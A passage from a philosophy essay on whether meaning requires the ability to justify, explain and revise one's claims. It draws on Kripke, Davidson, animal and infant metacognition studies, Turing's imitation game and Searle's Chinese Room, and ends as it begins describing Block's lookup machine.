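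*Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024) raises further problems about the past uses. People remember very few of them, and no two people share the same history, although everyone who uses "+" normally should answer 125. Neither problem seems fatal. Someone can hear that a note fits a tune without being able to recall the tune note by note, and the same note can fit two different tunes. The third problem is harder, because a real child's history is likely to contain slips, such as "12, 14, 15, 16" on the way to 40. If we say that 42 still fits what she has said because 15 was a mistake, we seem to be using the rule for counting by twos, and primitive normativity was supposed not to depend on any rule.

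### Two people and a ball

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that one creature alone could not fix what its responses were about. When Lena says "red" in front of a ball, the causes of her word include the ball, the light coming from it and the pattern on her retina. If Omar responds to the ball too, and each of them responds to the other's response, the ball is the place where the two lines of causes meet. Davidson called this arrangement triangulation. He also thought that it gives each speaker the idea of being wrong, because Omar may say "yellow" when Lena says "red", and they then have something to settle. (He drew a severe conclusion about animals from this.)

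Claudine Verheggen, who has reconstructed the argument, holds that standards of correctness can exist only for someone aware that she might be mistaken. In her view, only linguistic interaction with another person and a shared world can ground that awareness. This fits the test well, since it makes the exchange of challenges and corrections a condition of having content as well as a way for an examiner to detect it.

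But as a way out of the circle, triangulation faces much the same problem as the example of the people with the leaves. Two parrots could each squawk at a ball and at each other's squawks without disagreeing about anything. If Lena and Omar do disagree, what they say already has content. Verheggen accepts this and takes the argument to show that nobody can explain the standards that govern thought without presupposing that thinkers are already committed to them. It is also hard to see how triangulation would help Ruth, because she and her teacher can both look at a heap of marbles but not at the infinitely many sums that distinguish addition from its rivals.

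### Can a circular account be any use?

The circle does not worry some philosophers, because they never hoped to explain content in terms of something else. Buying and selling offer a comparison. Neither can be explained without mentioning the other, but it is still informative to learn that no one can buy unless someone sells. Similarly, it could be true and worth knowing that only creatures who can correct themselves have thoughts, even if describing them as correcting themselves already assumes that they have thoughts. Verheggen defends an approach of this kind, where the aim is to find necessary conditions for content that are far from trivial, without reducing content to something else.

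Thornton points out that people who reject reduction have trouble explaining how a child acquires her first concepts, because any account of how she goes from having none to having some risks becoming the reduction they reject. Ruth once could not count, and at some point her teachers' corrections must have begun to mean something to her.

A circular account is also much less useful in disputed cases. Everyone can agree that an agent who learns she was wrong and takes back her claim meant something by it. The dispute about the parrot is whether it ever does this or only stops making a noise. Someone who accepts the non-reductive version can therefore use it to describe agents already known to have thoughts, but needs other grounds for deciding whether the parrot is one of them.

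### Why dispositions may not be enough

The restricted version of the test relies on what an agent would do in suitable circumstances, which is an improvement on relying on what she has done. Wittgenstein had already shown that actual use and conscious experience don't determine meaning, and in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Paul Boghossian treats that much of Kripke's argument as indisputable. Whether dispositions do any better is more controversial. Even before her teacher asked, Ruth was disposed to answer 125 rather than 5, so it seems she can't have meant quaddition.

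Ruth's lifespan and brain are limited, so some numbers are too large for her to add under any circumstances. The sceptic can therefore choose a new function that agrees with addition for all the numbers she could add and gives 5 for the rest. All her dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition. Simon Blackburn replies that dispositions can extend to situations that will never arise. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if somebody strikes it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. But the glass could be the same glass on Alpha Centauri. Boghossian objects that Ruth would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't conclude that she has the potential to be world champion.

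Mistakes cause a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker, Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 and 19 make 28. On a simple theory, she means whatever function fits the answers she is disposed to give, so she means a strange function for which 28 is correct. The test improves on this theory because it also considers how she would respond to criticism. If Smith counted two heaps of nineteen marbles, she would presumably withdraw 28 and say 38. Her disposition to revise her answer shows that she doesn't accept the strange function's answer.

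But people also accept bad corrections. Smith might change 38 back to 28 if a confident friend told her to, and we don't want to say this shows what she means by "+". A defender of the test has to separate good corrections from bad ones without defining the good ones as those that bring her closer to the sum. Jared Warren has tried to do something similar for answers. He looks at what people overwhelmingly tend to say in normal circumstances, when they are clear-headed rather than drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person who gives the sum might mean addition and be right, or might mean a different function and be wrong. To rule out the second case, Warren would apparently have to count circumstances as normal only if the person in them means addition. The same objection applies to corrections.

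David Lewis appealed to something outside the speaker, the naturalness of properties and functions. He thought that some are more natural than others, and that an interpreter should prefer the more natural ones when a speaker's use leaves the choice open. He calls quaddition "worse by a disjunction" because its definition needs an "or else". Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties, such as being green, and mathematical functions.

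The community may be unable to settle what Ruth could not settle alone. Wright (1984) grants that a shared practice allows for a thin kind of correctness, but he thinks the community does no better than a solitary speaker at securing objective meaning, which settles what is correct in new cases whatever anybody goes on to say. Even all the additions that people will ever do are finite in number. Adding norms doesn't obviously help. Suppose that, as Brandom holds, Ruth's classmates are entitled to some moves after her "125" and not to others. Daniel Whiting describes such moves, before we assign them any meaning, as "normatively constrained noise- or mark-makings", and a pattern of permitted noises seems to have as many interpretations as a pattern of actual ones. Ginsborg's account faces a similar objection.

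A defender of the test could answer that it was never meant to settle which content an act has. Papic, in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, separates the question of what makes something a representation from the question of what makes it represent one thing and not another. The sceptic's examples are about the second question. The defender could assume that something makes "+" mean addition in English, and use the test only to decide when Ruth's use of it has content of her own. This is a reasonable way to limit the test, but it would no longer explain what having a particular content consists in. It would also be difficult to explain what makes addition, and not the rival function, Ruth's own content, because she is exactly as sensitive to one as to the other.

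The indeterminacy charge gives no reason to prefer other theories of content. Papic examines theories based on causes, biological function and conscious experience, and concludes that none of them shows what gives a representation the content it has.

### Does correctness involve an "ought"?

The discussion of norms so far rests on the assumption that if Ruth means addition by "+", she *ought* to answer 125. Kripke also assumes this, and he uses it against the appeal to dispositions, since Ruth's dispositions determine what she would answer, not what she should. Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi all deny that content is normative in this sense. They accept that "125" is correct and "5" is not, but deny that this by itself obliges Ruth to do anything.

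Cases where nobody would think of an obligation show the appeal of this view. A parcel may meet a post office's standard for the cheap rate, but it doesn't follow that the parcel ought to be light. Similarly, "125" meets the standard for being the sum of 68 and 57, but whether Ruth ought to write it may depend on whether she wants to pass the exam or has promised to be honest.

García-Carpintero's *Constitutive vs. Normative Accounts of Speech and Mental Acts* discusses at length a further argument from Glüer and Wikforss. If there is a norm, it must be possible to violate it. Suppose that to mean addition is partly to accept certain steps, such as the step from "8 and 7" to "15". Someone who never accepted any such steps would not be doing addition at all, and so would not have broken its rules. Hence the steps that make up a meaning can't also be duties that the meaning imposes.

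García-Carpintero accepts this, but he holds that norms apply to the act of asserting. A proposition only divides the ways the world might be into those it represents correctly and those it doesn't. The obligation arises when a person *asserts* the proposition, since a false assertion is a mistake and a made-up story is not. According to one well-known proposal, you must not assert something unless you know it, and people do violate that norm.

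This suits the test, which is about acts rather than bare propositions. But García-Carpintero adds that a rule which defines an act doesn't bind anyone merely by existing. He imagines card players who all say they are playing rummy, then find they disagree about whether a player may lay down more than one combination in a turn. What they have been doing fits two possible games, and it may be indeterminate which one they were playing. So the move from content to assertion explains where the "ought" comes from, but it doesn't remove the indeterminacy.

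If content is not normative, the repaired version of the test based on dispositions can treat correctness as plain truth and check whether Ruth tends to keep her answers true. The version based on commitments needs a real obligation to withdraw a false statement, which would have to come from the act of asserting, as García-Carpintero proposes, or from morality.

### What the evidential reading escapes

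The evidential reading avoids the regress. If Ruth's explanation is only a sign that she means something by "125", the explanation needs no further justification to have content. It can get its content from whatever gives content to anything. Her teacher must still understand the explanation before counting it as evidence, which means assuming that Ruth uses "eight" and "carry" in the usual way. This assumption is safe for a pupil the teacher has taught, but much riskier for an agent whose training she knows nothing about.

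The evidential reading escapes the circularity charge because it isn't an account of what meaning consists in. The teacher can therefore use Ruth's corrections as evidence of what Ruth means, and can describe her as "learning" that she was wrong. The dispute about norms doesn't affect this reading either, since corrections can be good evidence of meaning whether or not Ruth was obliged to make them.

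Indeterminacy is more complicated, but it is not very troubling as a doubt about evidence. Ruth's answer of 125 counts heavily against quaddition, though not against a function that diverges from addition only above a million. No finite number of questions would exclude every such rival, but finite evidence leaves rivals to almost any hypothesis. Ginsborg observes that a person could come to mean quaddition by a sign only by explicitly stipulating it, and the teacher knows that Ruth hasn't done this. The teacher can also appeal to simplicity. Kripke and Wright object to that appeal because Ruth doesn't have to *infer* what she herself means, but their objection doesn't apply to the teacher, who does have to infer it.

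Kripke's sceptic, however, argues that there is no fact about whether Ruth means addition. If the sceptic is right, her answers, explanations and corrections can't be evidence that she does, no matter how many there are. The evidential reading therefore doesn't escape this form of the charge. Its defender must assume that some fact makes Ruth mean addition, and that such a fact would normally show in how she answers questions.

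## Animals and infants that notice mistakes but cannot give reasons

Unlike the chicken-sexer, a dog can't say what would prove it wrong. If content requires the ability to justify and explain, neither dogs nor babies have thoughts with content. In 1972 the American philosopher Norman Malcolm gave an example that makes this hard to believe. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't notice the swerve, runs on to the oak and paws at the trunk, barking. Most people would say the dog wrongly thinks the cat is up the oak.

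If they are right, the dog has a thought with a correctness condition, and the test demands too much. Malcolm wanted to credit the dog with thinking while keeping a link between thought and language. He held that animals without language can think but have no thoughts (Griffin, 2018, *Brandom and the brutes*). This position is uncomfortable, because the dog can be mistaken only if there is something it thinks.

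### Davidson on the dog and the oak

Davidson retells Malcolm's story in *Rational Animals* (1982) and denies that the dog believes anything. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A creature with one belief must have many others, and the concepts that they involve.
2. A creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be false.
3. Only a creature with language has the concept of belief.
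4. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

The first premise raises a problem about which belief the dog has. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. It seems odd to say the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, but it isn't obvious why "the oak" describes its belief any better. Davidson thinks that being able to tell cats from other things isn't enough to give the dog the concept of a cat, which would require further beliefs, such as that cats are alive and can climb. He doesn't think this settles the matter, since the dog might have many beliefs of that kind. Griffin adds that a specific belief needn't be precise. Someone can believe that many people came to a meeting without believing any particular number, and the dog might similarly believe only that the cat is up there.

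Davidson supports the second premise with an example about surprise. Someone believes there is a coin in their pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. If they are surprised, he says, they have noticed a difference between what they believed and how things are, so they must have the idea of a belief that can be false. He supports the third premise by appealing to triangulation between two speakers.

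Critics most often reject the second premise. When I find my pocket empty, I stop believing that there is a coin in it and start believing that there isn't. Both beliefs are about the pocket, and although I may go on to think "So I was wrong", nothing in the example shows that I must. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies argues that "concept of belief" has several meanings, and that the premises are all true only if its meaning changes partway through, which makes the argument invalid. This could easily happen. If having the concept means being able to think about other people's false beliefs, many three-year-olds lack it, though they surely have beliefs. If it only means having a rough sense that things may not be as expected, an animal might have it without language.

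Davidson's requirement is also much stronger than sensitivity to correctness conditions, which a dog could in principle have without having the concept of belief.

### Recognising a corpse and recognising that something is dead

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Hauser looked for a standard that an animal could meet without speaking. In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991), they distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. Their example is a species of ant that carries its dead out of the nest. The ants rely on chemicals that a corpse gives off as it decays, and they will carry away almost anything an experimenter has daubed with oleic acid, including living nestmates. In normal conditions the ants do recognise dead ants, but Allen and Hauser deny that the ants recognise them *as* dead, because only the smell guides them.

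People can change what they accept as evidence of death. Someone who has mistaken a heavily drugged man for a corpse will check more carefully next time. Allen and Hauser suggest looking for the same flexibility in animals. In one of their thought experiments, a researcher gives an animal a drug that makes it seem dead to its companions. After it revives, the researcher repeats the procedure, first with the same animal and then with a different one. If the companions stop treating either drugged animal as dead, but still react normally to an animal they have seen killed, they are probably relying on more than outward signs. Allen and Hauser acknowledge that the experiment raises ethical difficulties.

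In Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, this idea becomes a three-part criterion. It is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X when it:

1. systematically tells some Xs from some non-Xs;
2. can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so; and
3. can learn to tell them apart better as a result of detecting those mistakes.

The words "as a result" matter because an animal can improve without noticing its own mistakes. The trained parrot's colour reports may improve because its trainer withholds food after a wrong squawk, though the parrot has not noticed any mistake itself. Allen thinks that an animal that does notice its mistakes must have some internal standard independent of what it is currently perceiving.

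The criterion seems too generous as a definition. A coin sorter could classify coins by width, weigh each one afterwards, send back any whose weight doesn't match, and adjust its width settings accordingly. It would tell coins apart, detect some of its errors and improve, yet most people would say that its owners supply the standard, as they do for the drinks machine. Allen can accept this, because he offers the criterion as evidence. He compares it to finding a victim's blood on someone's socks, which is a good reason to suspect murder, although murder doesn't consist in having bloody socks. This is the evidential reading of the test, with error correction in place of reasons.

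### Declining to answer

Researchers have mostly studied whether animals can tell when they are likely to make a mistake, which is slightly different from Allen's second condition. They call this metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes. In the 1995 study that began this work, J. David Smith and his colleagues trained a dolphin called Natua to press one lever for a high tone and another for a low one. The high tone was always 2,100 hertz, and the low tones ranged from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz, so some were almost indistinguishable from it. A third lever, described in Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, let Natua skip to an easier trial. Smith writes in *Inaugurating the Study of Animal Metacognition* that Natua mainly skipped trials near the limit of his ability to tell the tones apart, as people do.

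Natua also hesitated and waggled his head on some trials. Observers who didn't know the pitch of the tones rated this behaviour, and Smith et al. (2019) report that it followed the same curve as his use of the third lever. The experimenters had not trained him to waver, so this is some evidence that the difficult tones affected more than his choice of lever.

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested memory instead of hearing. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from four pictures to earn a favourite food. On two-thirds of the trials, it could decline the test before the four pictures appeared and receive a less attractive food. On the remaining third it had to take the test. The comparison between chosen and forced tests is the most important part of the design. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture half the time and otherwise guesses, with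 one chance in four of being right. Its accuracy on forced tests will be:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, or 62.5 per cent.

As an illustration, an animal that declines tests at random will also score 62.5 per cent on the tests it chooses, while one that declines whenever it has forgotten will score 100 per cent. Both of Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on those they had to take. They also declined more often after long delays, and *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* notes that they stayed accurate at those delays when they were free to decline.

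Smith's group obtained similar results with two rhesus monkeys that saw a series of images and then a single one. The monkeys could respond "there", "not there" or "don't know" (Wright, 2004, *Monkeys Show They Know What They Know*). Monkeys and people both chose "don't know" most often for the positions in the series that were hardest to remember.

In another experiment, Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys bet on answers they had already given, as a substitute for asking whether they were sure. After touching one of nine pictures, a monkey chose between two icons. One gave a large reward if its answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the other always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

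### Could simple learning explain it?

Natua earned fewer fish at tones just below 2,100 hertz, so he may have learned to press the third lever at those tones the same way he learned to press the other two. A monkey might likewise learn that tests after long delays go badly. Declining would then be just another trained response to a difficult tone or a long wait, and neither animal would need to monitor anything in its own mind.

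*Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) addressed this criticism by testing whether the monkeys' use of the decline option carried over to new kinds of test, and found that it did. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018), monkeys saw five images in a row and had to choose which of two had come first. They made more mistakes when the two had appeared close together, and were more likely to avoid those tests. Neither image on its own shows how close together the two had been, so the monkeys could hardly have been relying on a particular picture. More recently, *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* found that six monkeys judged their memories accurately both while waiting for a test and when taking it.

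Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, review this research and report a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain the findings. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that changed a monkey's memory but not what it saw. In one, a monkey still declined appropriately when researchers disrupted its memory with magnetic pulses. In a different kind of experiment, capuchin monkeys readily learned to press a button for "intermediate" patterns but rarely used an "uncertain" button, even when mistakes were heavily penalized. If "uncertain" were just another name for a middle category, they should have used that button as readily. But capuchins tolerate risk well, and may simply have preferred to guess.

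Peter Carruthers has a different objection, that the animals may only feel anxious or judge a choice risky, without knowing that they are uncertain. This matters a good deal for whether monkeys have thoughts about their own minds, but less for the test, because a monkey that declines out of anxiety still withholds a response when that response is likely to be wrong.

The more serious limitation is that a feeling of familiarity can mislead. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment in which the contrast of the pictures changed the monkeys' confidence without changing their accuracy. This shows that the monkeys were partly sensitive to how clear a picture was, not only to whether their answer was right. It doesn't show that monkeys have no thoughts, since human confidence goes wrong in similar ways. Declining to answer is also different from taking back an answer already given.

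### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested belief revision directly in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*. A chimpanzee received evidence that food was in one of two boxes, chose that box, and then received evidence for the other one. The animals tended to keep their first choice if the new evidence was weaker than the first, and to switch if it was stronger. A formal model of rational belief revision predicted this pattern.

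The most interesting experiment undermined the evidence for a chimpanzee's first choice. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes a chimpanzee that hears something bouncing in a box and takes it to be an apple. The experimenter then pulls out a stone, and the chimpanzee immediately chooses the other box. Tom, who copied his answer about prime numbers from Nora, would do something similar if he learned that she had guessed. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that changing one's mind when a reason is "defeated" is evidence that one is aware of why one holds a belief.

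That may go too far. A chimpanzee could become less confident that the first box contains food without thinking about its earlier belief or its reasons, just as I can stop believing there is a coin in my pocket without thinking "I was wrong". The fit with a formal model doesn't rule this out, since a creature can follow a rational pattern without representing it. Even so, the chimpanzee's choice depends on what the noise indicated, which makes it much closer to withdrawing a claim than the parrot's silence in daylight is.

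An experiment by Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues shows where apes and children differ. Participants chose the box that seemed to hold the larger reward. The experimenter then rotated both boxes so that lenses made the other reward look larger. Chimpanzees and five-year-olds looked into the boxes from above before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not. In a second version, the conflict came from a partner who had seen inside and pointed to the other box. Children of both ages tended to check, but according to Subias and colleagues, the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement.

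### Children who correct a puppet

In *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello studied how children respond to other people's mistakes. An adult taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then joined in and made a move that broke the rules. In a control condition, the puppet made the same movement in a setting where it wasn't a mistake. Both age groups more often protested, criticised the puppet or tried to teach it when the movement was a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly than the two-year-olds.

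The control condition shows that the children objected to the puppet making the movement *in this game*, not to the movement itself. They were sensitive to correctness conditions in the way a chess player is who objects to an illegal move, although few of them could have justified the rule. They were only a little older than Brandom's toddler who says "The house is on fire."

The finding has held up well with other games and other children. In a 2022 study by Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues, children aged five to eight in eight societies learned a sorting game and then watched another child apparently break its rules. In every society, the children intervened more often than when the other child followed the rules, but how often and how they intervened varied between societies.

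A follower of Davidson could accept all of this, because even the two-year-olds could already talk. Younger children are more relevant to his argument. Louise Goupil, Margaux Romand-Monnier and Sid Kouider (2016) hid a toy while twenty-month-olds watched, then later asked them to point to it. Some of the children could ask for help by looking at a parent. They tended to do this when they would otherwise have pointed to the wrong place, and they made mistakes less often than children who couldn't ask. Twenty-month-olds know some words, but they can't discuss whether a belief is true. Like Hampton's monkeys, they seemed to respond to not knowing without being able to say that they didn't know.

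### Does the test ask too much of a perceiver?

Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that philosophers such as Davidson and Sellars over-intellectualise representation. They require a creature to grasp the conditions that make it possible to represent an objective world, but Burge thinks it is enough for the creature's perceptual system to meet them. His main examples are perceptual constancies. As a person walks away from you, their image on your retina shrinks, but you don't see them shrinking, because your visual system separates size from distance. Many animals, including some insects, have such capacities. Burge thinks a perceptual state of this kind can be accurate or inaccurate, and so has content, even if the animal can't doubt or correct it.

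If Burge is right, condition 1 of the test can be met without condition 2, and sensitivity isn't necessary for content in general. His view explains why it is natural to call Malcolm's dog mistaken, and it fits the way psychologists describe vision. It is less of a problem for the test than it might seem, because the test is about acts such as statements and answers. The parrot can see a tomato accurately as red and round even though its squawk is not about the tomato. A defender of the test could therefore accept Burge's view of perception and still apply the test to statements, but would then have to admit that some content doesn't depend on being able to respond to criticism.

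Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin take the opposite view in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), denying that basic minds, including those of animals and young infants, have content. The dog is directed at the cat, and its behaviour is suited to finding cats, but nothing in the dog represents the cat as being up the oak. A state isn't true or false just because it reliably correlates with something in the world, as tree rings correlate with a tree's age. On their view, content arises only with shared practices that have standards for truth, which in practice means language.

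This would mean the animals are no longer counterexamples to the test. It is also easier to accept than Davidson's view, because it lets the dog have a mind, with goals and feelings. But Hutto and Myin still have to explain the dog's mistake. They can say that pawing at the oak fails to get the dog what it wants, but that would be equally true if the dog had seen the cat climb the oak and couldn't reach it. The chimpanzees are even harder for them, because it is difficult to explain why the stone made an animal switch boxes without saying that the animal had taken the noise to mean food.

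Griffin objects to the assumption that only language can provide the practices. He thinks Brandom could keep his inferential theory of content and drop the requirement to talk. One of his examples is a study of honeybees that had found food on a platform in the middle of a lake. When they returned to the hive and danced to show where it was, no other bees followed them out. After the experimenters towed the platform to the far shore, the same dance recruited many bees. Perhaps the other bees had understood the foragers' first report and declined to accept it, which would be a simple form of scorekeeping. Griffin doesn't insist on this interpretation, and there are other possible explanations for why bees might avoid flying out over water.

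### Revision before justification

A third response is to keep the test but give up the idea that an agent must pass all of it. The abilities it looks for can appear separately:

| Ability | Who shows it |
|---|---|
| Responding reliably | Ants that remove their dead; the parrot |
| Withholding a response that is likely to be wrong | Natua; rhesus monkeys; twenty-month-olds |
| Changing a choice when better evidence appears | Chimpanzees |
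| Dropping a choice when its support turns out to be bad | Chimpanzees |
| Objecting to another's mistake | Two- and three-year-olds |
| Giving reasons and explaining | Lena, aged seven |

This version puts revision before justification. That seems right for people too, since Griffin points out that experienced hunters are often very inarticulate about what they are doing, and doing something well is a different skill from giving reasons for it.

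However, an agent can be good at correcting itself from evidence and poor at responding to criticism, or the other way round. In O'Madagain's experiments, chimpanzees did better than three-year-olds when they saw conflicting evidence for themselves, and worse when a partner disagreed with them. Philosophers who follow Brandom will give more weight to criticism and those who follow Allen to evidence, and we can't tell from the experiments which view is right.

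Anyone who uses the graded test must also specify what comes in degrees. On the evidential reading, it is the likelihood that the agent's acts have content, which rises with each further ability. On the constitutive reading, content itself would have to come in degrees. Perhaps it could, if an agent's thoughts are only as detailed as the mistakes it can correct. Malcolm's dog might then think that the cat is up there without thinking that the cat is up an *oak*, because nothing the dog could discover about the species of the tree would make it stop barking.

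Whether the dog has even the rougher thought would depend on how it responds to evidence. If the cat miaowed from the maple, most dogs would probably run over to it, but so might a dog that had never had any view about the oak. It would be stronger evidence if the dog saw that the oak was empty, heard nothing from the maple, and then searched the other trees.

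## Turing's oral examination and Searle's room

Malcolm's dog may have thoughts that it can't defend, whereas a machine might be able to defend everything it said without meaning any of it. If such a machine is possible, passing the test is not sufficient for content, whether or not dogs have thoughts.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said he wouldn't accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that the game without the human player is an oral examination, which teachers already use to find out whether a pupil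 understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

Turing imagines an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's cheerful old gentleman, wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

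These questions already call for most of what the test requires. The machine justifies its wording by the metre and then by what people find flattering, and it explains what a phrase means. Revision is less obvious, because the line stays as it was. But the examiner proposes two changes, and a machine that accepted any word he suggested would have done badly. The machine also has to limit its claim about winter's days when he brings up Christmas, although it presents this as what it meant all along. It never admits a plain mistake, so a stricter examiner would add a question that requires it to.

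Jefferson had dismissed the artificial signalling of feelings as "an easy contrivance". Turing thinks this phrase fits a recording of someone reading a sonnet, switched on now and then. He doubts that Jefferson would apply it to answers as good and as sustained as these. He also says that we could raise the worry that only the machine could know whether it thinks about one another too, and that we avoid the argument by a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

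None of this implies that understanding *consists* in answering well. Turing also distinguishes errors of functioning, such as an electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, such as typing a false sentence. He says that errors of conclusion can arise only "when some meaning is attached to the output signals", but he doesn't say who has to attach it. If the users attach it, as the owners of the drinks machine do, the content is only derived.

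### A room that answers in Chinese

Thirty years later, the American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined someone who gives excellent answers that he doesn't understand. He was responding to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If you ask readers whether he ate the hamburger, they will say no, although the story doesn't mention this. The program could also answer such questions, because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

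Suppose a man who knows no Chinese is in a locked room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People pass him more Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules, which identify symbols only by their shapes, to work out which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the symbols they send him stories and questions, and call the symbols he returns answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

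The man understands no Chinese, yet he does everything that a computer running the program would do. Searle concludes that running a program is never sufficient by itself for intentionality. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine and would expect an artefact with the same causal powers to think too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his wider target as functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, whether neurons or transistors play that role. The constitutive reading of the test is similar to functionalism, because it makes content depend on what an agent can do with a claim.

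The original room only answers questions, but we can give the man a longer rule book that also tells him to record the symbols exchanged and use the record to choose the next ones. Someone outside asks why the customer can't have eaten the hamburger. The man matches the shapes and passes out a slip that reads, in Chinese, "People seldom eat food burned to a crisp." He passes out another with an explanation that a hamburger is minced beef in a bun. The person outside then reveals that the story was missing its last page, on which the customer admits to eating half. The next slip reads, "Then I was wrong. He ate some of it."

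The room has now justified, explained and revised its answer, but the man has only followed more rules of the same kind. He can't tell which slip was the defence and which was the withdrawal. If the original room understood nothing, it is hard to see why these extra slips would change that. So if the argument succeeds against Schank's program, it also succeeds against the test.

However, the test applies to the agent who performs the act, and the man fails it. If you ask him in English what his last slip meant, he won't know. If you tell him in English about the missing page, his Chinese answers won't change. He neither passes nor understands, so his ignorance is not a counterexample to the test's sufficiency. If anything passes, it is the room as a whole, so Searle needs to show that the room doesn't understand.

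### Does the whole room understand?

Some of Searle's critics said that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stock of symbols, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle calls this the systems reply. He answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him. Since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, neither would the system.

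This last step is doubtful, because something can be true of a part of a man without being true of him, as his heart can be the size of a fist. The man who has memorised the rules also gives conflicting answers. If you ask him in English whether he understands Chinese, he says no, but if you ask him in Chinese, the answer that comes out is yes. If he has read the hamburger story in English too, telling him in Chinese about the missing page will change his Chinese answers but not what he says about the story in English. Someone keeping score in Brandom's way would need two scorecards for him. On the constitutive reading, there seem to be two agents in one body, and the man can speak for only one of them.

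Searle considers something like this when he says that the English "subsystem" knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But with the longer rule book, the question "What is a hamburger?" gets as good an answer in Chinese as in English. To dismiss the Chinese answer, he must assume that symbol manipulation could never amount to knowing what a word refers to, which is what the example was meant to establish. He complains that the systems reply "begs the question" by insisting that the system must understand. Both complaints seem fair to me, so the example can't settle the dispute by itself.

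Searle also argues that the systems reply would credit too many things with understanding, since a stomach processes information at some level of description, and people can treat its inputs and outputs as information. That is a good objection to the view that anything running a program has a mind, but the test is more selective. An interpreter would have to invent a new code after each contraction to read a stomach's contractions as a defence of some claim about hamburgers, whereas anyone can read the room's answers with a dictionary printed before the conversation began.

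### A camera and a hamburger

A different group of critics wanted to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this robot reply with causal theories of reference, on which a word is about hamburgers because its use is causally connected to them in the right way. Searle replies that the camera would only send the man more symbols. The man wouldn't know that they came from a camera, or that some of the symbols he passed out moved the robot's legs.

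This shows that the man learns nothing from the connections, but it doesn't show that they make no difference. On a causal theory, speakers needn't know about the connections that give their words reference. A child can use the name "Napoleon" to talk about Napoleon without knowing how the name reached her.

If the critics are right, though, their reply helps the robot but also implies that a written examination is not sufficient. Two rooms could give exactly the same written answers when only the one with the right connections was talking about hamburgers. An examiner could respond by bringing objects into the examination, as Omar did when he carried the ball into the daylight, since a room without a camera cannot be corrected in that way. Such connections matter less in arithmetic, because a number such as 91 cannot be put in front of a camera. The robot reply therefore gives us reason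 to doubt that the original room is talking about hamburgers, but little reason to doubt that it could talk about prime numbers.

Searle concedes that we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit intentionality to a robot whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's over a wide range, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would change his mind on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. Other critics point out that behaviour is also our only evidence that other people understand. Searle answers that the issue is what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do.

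So Searle accepts something close to the evidential reading, but he thinks that knowing the mechanism can cancel the evidence. He argues against the constitutive reading and against the claim that performance is sufficient for understanding. His argument would refute both if it showed that the whole room understands nothing, but it shows this only of the man, so it refutes neither.

### A machine that looks up every reply

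In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that is much simpler than the room. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956, as Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, points out. Programmers would build the machine as follows:

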